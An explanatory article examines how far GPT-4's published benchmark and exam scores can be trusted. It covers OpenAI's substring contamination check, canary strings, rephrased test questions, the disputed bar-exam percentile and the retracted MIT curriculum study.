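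The evidence that GPT-4 reproduced solutions is mixed. On Project Euler, it almost certainly recalled some of the numerical answers. Roberts and colleagues were fairly sure in their slides that memorisation had occurred there, because GPT-4 got any answers right at all. On Codeforces, memory very probably helped, but acceptance rates and pass rates show only whether a program works, not whether it was copied or newly written from a remembered idea. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare GPT-4's programs with solutions that were public before September 2021. Even a close match would mean little for the easiest problems, which have only a few natural solutions.

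Neither study shows that GPT-4 could not reason. It solved more than one in ten newer easy problems under strict scoring, with little chance of having seen them. It also wrote slow but correct programs for two much harder problems, which shows that it could sometimes understand a new task and find a crude way to do it. But it scored zero on newer medium and hard problems, which is a real weakness. Huang and colleagues tried to improve the results by training models further on programming problems, prompting them to reason step by step and simplifying the problem descriptions, but no method helped consistently. In late 2023, a programmer with a new problem of medium difficulty had good reason to expect GPT-4 to fail, even though it had solved more than 40% of the older problems at that level.

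## Could OpenAI's own check detect test questions in the training data?

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data for test questions, and it described its search in two short appendices to the technical report. It looked for pieces of each question in the pre-training data, set aside the questions it found and recalculated the scores without them. It concluded that contamination had very little effect on the exam results.

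### Three random pieces

The method was a substring match, which looks for short stretches of a test question in the training data. It has four steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three random 50-character pieces of the question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three pieces appears exactly in the training data.
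4. Discard the flagged questions and score the model on the rest.

Removing spaces and symbols is sensible because copies of a question often differ in punctuation and line breaks. But any other difference within a piece, even one letter, prevents a match.

Let *q* be the share of a question's 50-character pieces that survive unchanged in the training data. A random piece misses with probability 1 − *q*, so all three miss with probability (1 − *q*)^3, and

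chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q*)^3

The check always finds an exact copy, for which *q* = 1. The chance of detection is about 88% if half of the pieces survive (*q* = 0.5), 49% (1 − 0.8^3) at *q* = 0.2, and 14% at *q* = 0.05. If no piece survives, the check cannot find the question.

A few small edits can change most of the pieces, because the pieces overlap. A question of 300 characters contains 251 pieces. Replacing one five-letter name in the middle changes 54 of them, which leaves 78% intact and a 99% chance of detection. Four such replacements, spread through the question, leave only 14% intact and a 36% chance of detection.

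In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" and objected that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. The objection overstates the problem for a long question with one new name, but it is about right for a short word problem with a name or number in every line.

They suggested comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two versions of the same question should have similar embeddings even if they share few words. However, they acknowledged that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

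OpenAI's check was about as crude as others of its time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI had looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3, and for PaLM, Google counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word runs appeared in the training data. Both methods also rely on exact wording.

OpenAI could have avoided the weakness of random sampling. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, looks up 50-character pieces starting at every word of a question. It classes the question as clean if fewer than 20% of the pieces appear in the collection, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious otherwise. If 20% of each question's pieces appeared in the training data, OpenAI's check would flag only about half of the questions, depending on which pieces it happened to sample.

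### Missed copies and false alarms

OpenAI admitted that its check could miss a match if the wording differed slightly (a false negative) or flag a question wrongly (a false positive). The check searched for the question and any accompanying text but ignored the answer, and sometimes left out the multiple-choice options. OpenAI thought these omissions might increase false positives.

For example, one of the MMLU questions printed in the technical report is "Why is the sky blue?", followed by four possible explanations. Without the options, the check would search for "Whyistheskyblue", which must match many web pages that have nothing to do with MMLU.

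The exam results contain a clearer sign of false positives. For the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, OpenAI used the 2022 free-response questions, which did not exist in September 2021, when most of the training data ended. Yet the check flagged all three questions on each of the two English exams, four of the five in US history and three of the five in world history. A little newer material did enter the training data, but a more likely explanation is that these exams repeat much of their wording every year and quote poems, speeches and letters that have long been online. GPT-4 had probably seen the quoted texts and the standard instructions without seeing the questions.

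The check can also produce false negatives because it ignores the answers. If a programmer posts a solution on GitHub without the problem description, the check finds no match, even though the solution is what a model would need to memorize.

OpenAI did not check the post-training data, arguing that it was vastly smaller than the pre-training data and unlikely to contain any particular question. Post-training data can still contain many test questions, however. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked at Olmo 3, a recent model whose training data is public. They found that its post-training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. For GPT-4, average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams barely changed during post-training,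 so contamination at that stage cannot have raised the exam scores by much overall.

### What the check found

The exams were official past papers or practice tests from books that OpenAI had bought. OpenAI flagged none of the bar exam, none of its Codeforces problems and none of its 166 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. But it flagged both essay tasks in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to postgraduate courses.

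The zero for Codeforces is unsurprising because OpenAI used recent contests. The zero for the bar exam is more informative. Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out that a long bar exam question may contain 1,500 different pieces, so checking three of them reveals little about the rest of that question. But the exam has many questions, and the check took three pieces from each. If 20 questions had each had a tenth of their text in the training data, the chance of the check flagging none would have been 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. OpenAI can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-4's pre-training data did not contain many literal copies from this exam. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the questions were probably new, since OpenAI had outside collaborators, the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre, run the exam.

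The next table gives the results for five tests that had some flagged questions. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, and the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program is a set of practice questions for doctors.

| Test | Questions | Share flagged | Overall score | Score on unflagged questions | Score on flagged questions | "Degradation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 39% | 76.00% | 83.61% | 64.10% | 10.01% |
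| AP Macroeconomics, multiple choice | 30 | 13% | 76.67% | 73.08% | 100% | −4.68% |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 82% | 72.73% | 60.00% | 75.56% | −17.50% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 19% | 74.72% | 75.11% | 73.00% | 0.52% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 25% | 67.0% | 65.58% | not given | −2.12% |

For each exam, OpenAI calculated a final score with the flagged questions and one without, and published the lower of the two. It was less cautious with HumanEval, for which the headline figure was 67.0%, not the lower 65.58%. OpenAI also used HumanEval to test its forecasts of GPT-4's abilities.

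The full HumanEval set was on GitHub before the training cutoff, which explains the high share of flagged problems. OpenAI gave no separate score for the flagged problems, but its other figures imply that GPT-4 scored about 71% on them, about six percentage points higher than on the rest. With only about 41 flagged problems, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

For most other benchmarks, OpenAI checked a random sample of 1,000 questions. It flagged about 0.6% of the sample for MMLU and about 21% for DROP, a reading test. The DROP figure probably includes many false positives, because the test's passages come from Wikipedia and a match on a passage doesn't mean that GPT-4 had seen the question. Removing the flagged questions barely changed the DROP score, from 82.5 to 82.8.

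The MMLU figure is surprisingly low for a benchmark that students compiled from free websites. When Meta analyzed its Llama 2 model, it found that more than 10% of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated. Meta's training data may have contained more of the questions, or Meta's search may have been more sensitive.

OpenAI had stronger evidence for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on private, never-published questions and 95.6% on the public ones, which OpenAI had excluded from training. This comparison is more convincing than a low flag rate because it doesn't depend on substring matching for the private questions.

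### How a large gap becomes a small number

OpenAI summarised its exam results in a column headed "Degradation", which the caption defines as the score on unflagged questions minus the score on flagged ones. By that definition, the LSAT figure would be 83.61 − 64.10 = 19.51 percentage points, but the column gives 10.01%. The AP Macroeconomics figure would be 73.08 − 100 = −26.92 points, but the column gives −4.68%.

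The published figures match a different calculation, the relative change from the overall score to the unflagged score:

LSAT: (83.61 − 76.00) / 76.00 = 10.01%

AP Macroeconomics: (73.08 − 76.67) / 76.67 = −4.68%

The name is also confusing, because a positive "degradation" means that the score rises when the flagged questions are removed.

The relative change is smaller than the gap because the overall score already includes the flagged questions. With *c* as the share of flagged questions, *s* as the score on them and *u* as the score on the others, the earlier formula for the overall score gives

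*u* − overall score = *c* × (*u* − *s*)

The change in the score therefore equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the share of questions flagged. In AP Macroeconomics, OpenAI flagged only 4 of the 30 questions, so a gap of about 27 points changed the score by 3.6 points. In the multiple-choice part of AP Art History, it flagged one question out of 80, so the "degradation" column could hardly show any effect. GPT-4 got that question right, compared with 81% of the others, and the "degradation" was −0.29%.

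The figures in the column are still useful for correcting the published score, because they show how much it depends on the flagged questions. But they do not show how much GPT-4 benefited from having seen a question, and readers who relied on the caption would have thought the two groups' scores were much closer than they were.

### Did GPT-4 do better on flagged questions?

GPT-4 did much worse on the flagged LSAT questions than on the rest, getting 25 of the 39 flagged questions right and 51 of the other 61. If it had memorised the flagged questions, it should have done better on them.

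Training on a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it. The flagged questions may have been harder, as Kaitchup suggests. LSAT questions often share a reading passage, so one passage available online could lead the check to flag several questions of the same kind. Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If two groups of these sizes were equally hard, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. But OpenAI's table allows 34 such comparisons, so about one gap like this is to be expected.

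OpenAI converted the score on the 61 unflagged questions into an LSAT score of 169, up from 163 for the full test. Kaitchup objects that nobody has sat a 61-question LSAT, and that a score on this scale means little if the excluded questions were the hardest.

Many of the other groups are too small to interpret individually. GPT-4 got all four flagged AP Macroeconomics questions right, but with its 73% accuracy on the unflagged questions, it would do that about 29% of the time. AP English Literature had only ten unflagged questions, and five of the multiple-choice tests had only one flagged question.

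The exams are more informative taken together. GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions in 17 of the 34 comparisons, worse in 16, and the same in one. OpenAI likewise wrote that the degradation was "as often positive as negative".

The question counts support it too. Across 26 multiple-choice exams (excluding the Biology Olympiad, whose published figures are inconsistent), GPT-4 answered 401 of 520 flagged questions correctly. It would have got about 406 right if it had matched its accuracy on each exam's unflagged questions, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the flagged questions were about as hard as the others, GPT-4 is unlikely to have had an average advantage of more than five percentage points on them.

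This is good evidence that the questions OpenAI flagged did not inflate the exam scores much. It is weaker evidence about contamination in general, because the comparison only works if the check sorts the questions correctly. Suppose GPT-4 gets 60% of new questions right and 90% of those it has seen. If half of the flagged questions are false positives, it will score 75% on the flagged group. If the check missed reworded copies of 40% of the other questions, it will score 72% on that group. The gap would be only three points, even though memorisation added 30 points on the questions GPT-4 had seen. The unflagged score would also be 12 points above the model's true ability.

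There is no evidence that the errors were this large. But the AP free-response questions suggest that false positives were common in some exams, and OpenAI had no estimate of the false negatives. Its check therefore could not fully support its conclusion that contamination was not a substantive problem for the overall results.

### Why the canary strings did not keep BIG-bench out

OpenAI's contamination check did catch a serious problem with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks written by many researchers, and OpenAI dropped the benchmark from its results.

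The creators of BIG-bench tried to keep it out of training data by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of letters and numbers, in the benchmark's files. A developer can search the training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. This is far easier than looking for reworded questions, because the string is always the same. But the method works only if developers run the search and people who copy the tasks also copy the string. OpenAI did not explain what had gone wrong.

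jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) passes on a finding that the GPT-4 base model could reproduce the canary string itself. This alone does not show that the model had seen the tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI testing. The same finding includes better evidence: the model accurately recalled large portions of the code for 4 of the 19 tasks tried, one of them on simple arithmetic. Since OpenAI had already dropped BIG-bench, this did not affect any published GPT-4 score. It does show that test material could pass through OpenAI's data preparation even when it carried a label asking developers to remove it.

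*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that later models have reproduced the string too, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google chooses to look for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by canary string. A Google employee argued in the comments that this method is stronger because it also catches copies without the string. The post's author thought it weaker because it leaves in other material about benchmarks that the string would have caught. Developers could use both methods, since each catches material the other misses.

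OpenAI now recommends the stricter practice. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called for "strict adherence to canary strings" when developers filter training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in February 2026, partly because all of the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

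### Mathematics problems that OpenAI added on purpose

GSM-8K contains word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH contains harder problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry. Each has a training set, which developers may use to improve their models, and a separate test set for scoring them. To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI included problems from both training sets in its training data. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the total training, and OpenAI held some back, so GPT-4 may or may not have been trained on any particular one.

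OpenAI did not say how much of BIG-bench or the two training sets was in GPT-4's training data, so Prabhu had to assume 100% for each in *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, his proposal for an entry in a public database of contaminated benchmarks.

Training a model on a benchmark's training set is normal, but it changes what the score means. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's result as partway between a test of general ability and a score from a system tuned for that benchmark.

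In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GSM-8K's training and test sets also contain problems that are almost the same apart from the names and numbers. In one test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. In the matching training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison. The answer to both is the sum of the other two people's current ages.

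OpenAI's check flagged about 1% of the GSM-8K test questions it sampled, but it would miss a pair like this because the two problems share no 50-character stretch. Whether such a pair counts as contamination is debatable, and Yang and colleagues left the question open. A pupil who has practised on Diane's problem has learned a method that also works for Emil's. But a model that has learned only that method may fail on problems with a different structure. Researchers could test for this with GSM1k, a later set of new problems in the same style.

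Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap in MATH, whose training set contains reworded versions of 79 test problems, 1.6% of the test set. One test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. This overlap did not affect OpenAI's table of benchmark results, which did not include a MATH score.

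### Rephrased questions

Yang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, also tested how much a model could gain from questions that string matching cannot find. They had a language model rewrite the test questions of three benchmarks, and repeated the rewriting when their check for shared wording still found a match. In one GSM-8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem was reworded similarly. The longest string the two versions share is "muffins for her friends", which is 20 characters without spaces, so OpenAI's check could not have matched them.

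The team then trained small models from Meta on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals.

| Benchmark | Meta's model before | After training on rewritten test questions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

These models scored highly because they were trained on reworded test questions, with 16 passes through the MMLU set, not because they had become as capable as GPT-4. A reworded question in GPT-4's training data would have been one page among billions, perhaps appearing only once, so the gains in the table don't show how much GPT-4's scores were inflated. The experiment does show that a model trained on the whole test can score highly without string matching detecting the contamination.

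Yang and colleagues looked for rewritten test questions by using embeddings to find the training texts most similar to each question, then asking GPT-4 whether any of them was a version of it. On 200 pairs of HumanEval problems, half rewritten in Python and half unrelated, this method was almost perfect, while a search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the rewritten ones.

They also applied it to public training data. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, they found rewritten versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems (18.9%). In a 16-gigabyte sample of another collection, RedPajama, they found 14 (8.5%). GPT-4's training data probably included much of the same public code, so it may well have contained more than the 25% of HumanEval problems that OpenAI flagged.

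In more recent work, Spiesberger and colleagues tested OpenAI's check directly. They searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", which are texts that set the same task as a test question, set a more general one, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test set and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Of the seven filtering methods they then tested on these pairs of questions and duplicates, OpenAI's 50-character match was the best single method, but it removed only 6.52% of the pairs for Codeforces and 0.27% for MBPP.

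These percentages do not mean OpenAI missed more than 93% of the contaminated questions in GPT-4's tests. Most semantic duplicates have different wording by definition, and the Olmo team had already filtered the data with a similar method, which would have removed many easy matches. The percentages also count pairs, and a question with many duplicates needs only one match to be flagged. Some pairs also match much more loosely than the reworded questions of Yang and colleagues, and training is partly meant to teach a model general methods from related problems.

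Spiesberger and colleagues found that such texts can raise scores even when they are rare. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP question. They added artificial duplicates at that rate for half of the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and trained three small models on the mixture. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points compared with models trained on clean data. The models had therefore learned something about this type of question beyond the individual answers. Searching for copies of each test question would not reveal this advantage, because the added data contained no copies of the questions in the other half.

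Searching training data for reworded passages has become easier. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that can search 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for passages that have a similar meaning or differ only in a number, such as "Alice has 8 pens" and "Alice has 5 pens". OpenAI could run such a search on GPT-4's training data if it has kept the data, but outsiders still could not.

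## Did GPT-4's exam scores mean what was claimed for them?

A score can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions. OpenAI found no copies of the bar exam in GPT-4's training data, but its claim that the model outscored about 90% of test takers depended on which test takers OpenAI compared it with.

### How the bar exam works

American states license their own lawyers, and many of them use the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test spread over two days. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, gave it to GPT-4 before the model's release, together with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, reported these results:

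| Part of the exam | Task | Time | Points available | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essays on points of law | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |

The total is 297, one point below the 298 that OpenAI published. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and the most common is 270, so GPT-4 passed comfortably with either score.

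GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with a human average of about 68%. It did best on contracts (88.1%) and scored below the human average on constitutional law and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence).

The essay questions came from the July 2022 exam, held ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice test of official past exam questions that the examiners sell. Narayanan and Kapoor had guessed that OpenAI's partners used fresh questions, but this was true only of the essay questions.

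### Where the 90th percentile came from

A score at the 90th percentile is higher than the scores of 90% of test takers. For most of the exams, OpenAI explained how it had calculated the percentile or listed a source. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found nothing about the bar exam in any of the listed sources. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles.

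Martínez found a likely origin of the percentile claim in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues. They wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Illinois then still set its own exam, similar to the Uniform Bar Exam, and published a chart for converting scores to percentiles.

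States hold the bar exam in February and July, and most February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February chart but only the 70th on the July chart. On the July chart, 290 was at the 59th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 falls at about the 68th. GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile among July candidates.

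### First-time candidates and qualified lawyers

July candidates also include some repeaters, about 23% nationally, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. The mean multiple-choice score for first-timers was 143.8, and examiners scale the written half to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the spread from the pass mark and pass rate in New York, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's distance above the mean is then

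(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point, so GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile.

Some first-timers fail and never become lawyers. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, who made up about 31% of first-timers. The share of the remaining group that scored below GPT-4 is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his results give the 45th, which is correct for GPT-4's actual score. The higher figure is for a score of 300, where the same calculation is (64 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 48%.

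| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for the written half is probably somewhat too low. Martínez treated everyone who scored below 135 out of 200 on that half as having failed the exam, but a candidate with weak essays can still pass with a strong multiple-choice score. He acknowledged that the assumption was implausible but argued that the errors on the two halves would cancel out. They would not, because removing low scorers from the comparison group lowers GPT-4's rank on both halves.

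The group that passed is the right comparison for judging GPT-4 against lawyers, and either of the two middle rows is right for judging it against typical candidates. The February group consists mainly of people who had already failed the same exam, so it is the hardest to justify, especially since OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative.

Even the group that passed is an imperfect stand-in for good lawyers. Most people take the bar exam only to pass it and gain little by scoring 330 instead of 275, so a model that ranks in the middle of this group has matched people who had no strong reason to aim higher.

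The universities involved also disagreed about the percentile. Illinois Tech announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4 had scored 75%, against an average of 68%, placing it in the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, where Katz also has a post, used almost the same sentence but put GPT-4 in the top 15%. The 75% is the score on the multiple-choice half alone. The top 15% is about right for that half among July candidates, but neither announcement mentioned that GPT-4 had done worse on the essays.

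### Katz and Bommarito's reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 might rank higher against more recent candidates.

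Neither reason answers Martínez's main objection, which is that February candidates are unusually weak. Stricter essay marking would justify a higher score, but the dispute is about how 298 compares with other people's scores. Martínez's July chart also dates from before the pandemic, so the choice of year cannot explain the gap between the 68th and 90th percentiles. The two professors had a fair point about emphasis, since their paper was mainly about whether GPT-4 would pass. The percentile appeared only in a footnote until OpenAI put it at the centre of its announcement.

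Even by Martínez's lower figures, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5. By his method, GPT-3.5's score of 213 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, about 60 percentile points below GPT-4's.

### Doubts about the essay marks

Martínez also confirmed the multiple-choice score itself. He repeated that half of the exam 50 times with the same official questions, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly the original figure.

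GPT-4's score depends on how the tester words the request. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, its accuracy was 70.9%. When he first gave it sample questions with worked answers, its accuracy was 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

The essays are much harder to check. Official graders receive a detailed marking guide and training. They first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they mark consistently. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's essays together. As Martínez points out in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, they reported no marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and they knew at first which answers came from GPT-4. They compared its essays with sample answers that the Maryland examiners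 had published as "good", but nobody knows what marks those samples received.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged they could not reproduce the official process. They tried to mark strictly, and other lawyers who saw selected answers gave the same marks or higher ones. They also published all the essays so readers could judge for themselves, which OpenAI did not do for most of its exams.

GPT-4 also had help that a human candidate would not get. The team gave it one part of each essay question at a time and lightly edited the wording, because this produced more detailed answers.

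The conversion from marks to points is also doubtful. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both the essays and the practical tasks, and its 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the 120 and 80 available, which suggests a simple proportional conversion. In a real exam, examiners adjust the written marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the points for a 4.2 depend on how well other candidates wrote. The simple conversion may not be far off, since a 4 generally counts as a pass and would convert to about 133 out of 200, close to half of a passing total of 270. But an error of a few points matters for a percentile. Martínez calculated that nine fewer points on the written half would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half.

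Because GPT-4 had done badly on other writing tests, he suspected that the true marks were lower. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, for example, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than GPT-3.5. His suspicion was reasonable, although analysing literature is quite different from applying legal rules.

Even so, GPT-4 is unlikely to have failed the exam. With 158 points from the multiple-choice half, it needed 112 of the 200 written points to reach 270. To fail, its average written mark would have had to fall from 4.2 to below about 3.4 on the team's own scale. Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate marking could have changed the result.

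### The perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues published *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, which appeared to show that GPT-4 could complete an entire degree course. They collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested GPT-4 on 288 of them, and reported a "perfect solve rate". The result spread quickly on Twitter, often as the claim that GPT-4 had scored 100% on the curriculum.

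The test had several stages. GPT-4 first answered every question without help. A second copy of GPT-4 then compared each answer with the official solution and gave it a mark from 0 to 5. Any question that did not get full marks went on to the next stage, where GPT-4 tried again with more help:

1. With no examples, GPT-4 solved 90% of the questions.
2. With the three most similar questions and their solutions in the prompt, the total rose to 93%.
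3. With an instruction to reason step by step as well, it rose to 95%.
4. After GPT-4 had criticised and revised its own answers, it rose to 97%.
5. After GPT-4 had answered in the role of various named experts, it reached 100%.

Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on 16 June and began to doubt the dataset within two hours. In their published critique, they compared GPT-4 to a student "who was fed the answers to a test right before taking it".

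The leak happened at the second stage. Showing a model a few solved examples is normal, and it is fair if the examples differ enough from the test question. But the program searched for the most similar questions in a collection that contained near-copies. Proginn's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑*, a Chinese summary of the critique, reports that 14 of the 288 test questions were duplicates and that some examples matched the test question word for word. Many MIT problems have several parts, and the researchers had put each problem's introduction before every one of its parts, so the search would easily find another part of the same problem, whose solution might contain the answer.

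The students found at least ten questions, about 4% of the test, that nobody could solve from the information given. One was a variation on "problem 2" and asked for a comparison with it, but the dataset did not include problem 2. Another was a statement with no question. An honest grader could not have given full marks for these, so a score of 100% was a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Faulty grading at MIT

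The leaked answers can't explain most of the inflated score, though they attracted the most attention. According to the paper, GPT-4 had already reached 90% before it saw any examples. Chowdhuri and the other students reran that first stage and marked the answers themselves, with help from volunteers with doctoral-level expertise. They had marked 96 questions when they reported their results, and judged about 58% of the answers correct and 32% incorrect. The remaining answers were either mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions.

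This regrade was incomplete, and the students warned that they had not yet double-checked the marks. With 96 questions, chance could also move the result by about ten percentage points in either direction. Even so, the gap between 58% and 90% is large, most likely because GPT-4 graded too leniently.

The original paper contains another sign of generous grading. For 147 question parts in the full dataset, the official solution was an image, such as a graph or diagram. GPT-4 wrote only text, but its automatic grader counted 89% of these answers as correct. Some may have described the right graph in words or included code to draw it, but 89% is hard to believe. GPT-3.5 solved only 6% of the image questions in the same dataset.

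Repeated attempts made the grading errors worse. Suppose the grader accepts one wrong answer in five. If GPT-4 gives a new wrong answer at each of the five stages, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The procedure would have been unfair even with a perfect grader, because it used the official solutions to decide which questions GPT-4 should try again. People taking an exam are not told which answers are wrong and given four more attempts. With five attempts, a candidate could try every option on a four-option multiple-choice question.

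Wccftech (2023) also lists programming errors that the students' critique identified, including swapped inputs that gave GPT-4 confused instructions at the first stage. These errors may have lowered some scores rather than raised them.

On 24 June, three professors who had co-authored the paper, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement saying that Iddo Drori, the senior researcher, had posted it online without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing of problems that needed correction. The statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarised an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Solar-Lezama also said that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

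The MIT researchers took some care to avoid contamination. They used materials from the previous two years and planned to share the full dataset only under an agreement, to keep it out of future training data. But the leak was in the test procedure, so it would have helped even a model whose training data contained nothing from MIT, and OpenAI itself could not have found it by searching GPT-4's training data.

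Other evidence also suggests that GPT-4's academic performance was fair but not perfect. Li (2025) cites a study that graded its answers to undergraduate questions in computer science theory at about a B−. Later models have come much closer to what the 2023 paper described. In August 2026, a committee at MIT (2026) reported that AI could produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum.

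### Exams designed for people

Several researchers argued that human exams have little construct validity when given to language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people think it measures. A test may lack it even if the questions are clean, the grading is careful and the comparison group is sensible.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this their main argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and considered it a deeper problem than contamination. A bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do, but it is useful because people who have the skills it tests tend to have others it doesn't test. Someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute can probably also read a real contract, notice that a page is missing and ask the client about it, so examiners don't have to test all of this separately.

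Exam scores can indicate a person's wider ability because of the way people learn, but the same may not be true of a machine. A child who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in a second is probably gifted at mathematics. A pocket calculator can do the same, but its correct answer gives no reason to expect that it can do anything else.

The main worry with language models is the size of their training data. Even if a model has never seen a particular exam question, it has probably seen many similar ones, so it can often succeed with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Training on other bar exam questions could therefore raise a model's score more than its usefulness to a lawyer. Spiesberger and colleagues later found a gain of this kind in an experiment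 with short-story puzzles.

The bar exam makes the problem worse because it rewards legal knowledge, and knowledge is a language model's greatest strength. Martínez notes that GPT-4, unlike human test-takers, in effect takes the exam open-book because it has absorbed so much legal text in training. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected models to struggle when a court had just changed the law or a new technology raised new legal questions, because they would have little earlier text to draw on. They credited the linguist Emily Bender with the general point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots.

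*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) collected similar views from other researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said of a machine's result on a human test, "It doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human." Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind made the same point about psychological tests, which rely on assumptions about people that may not hold for models.

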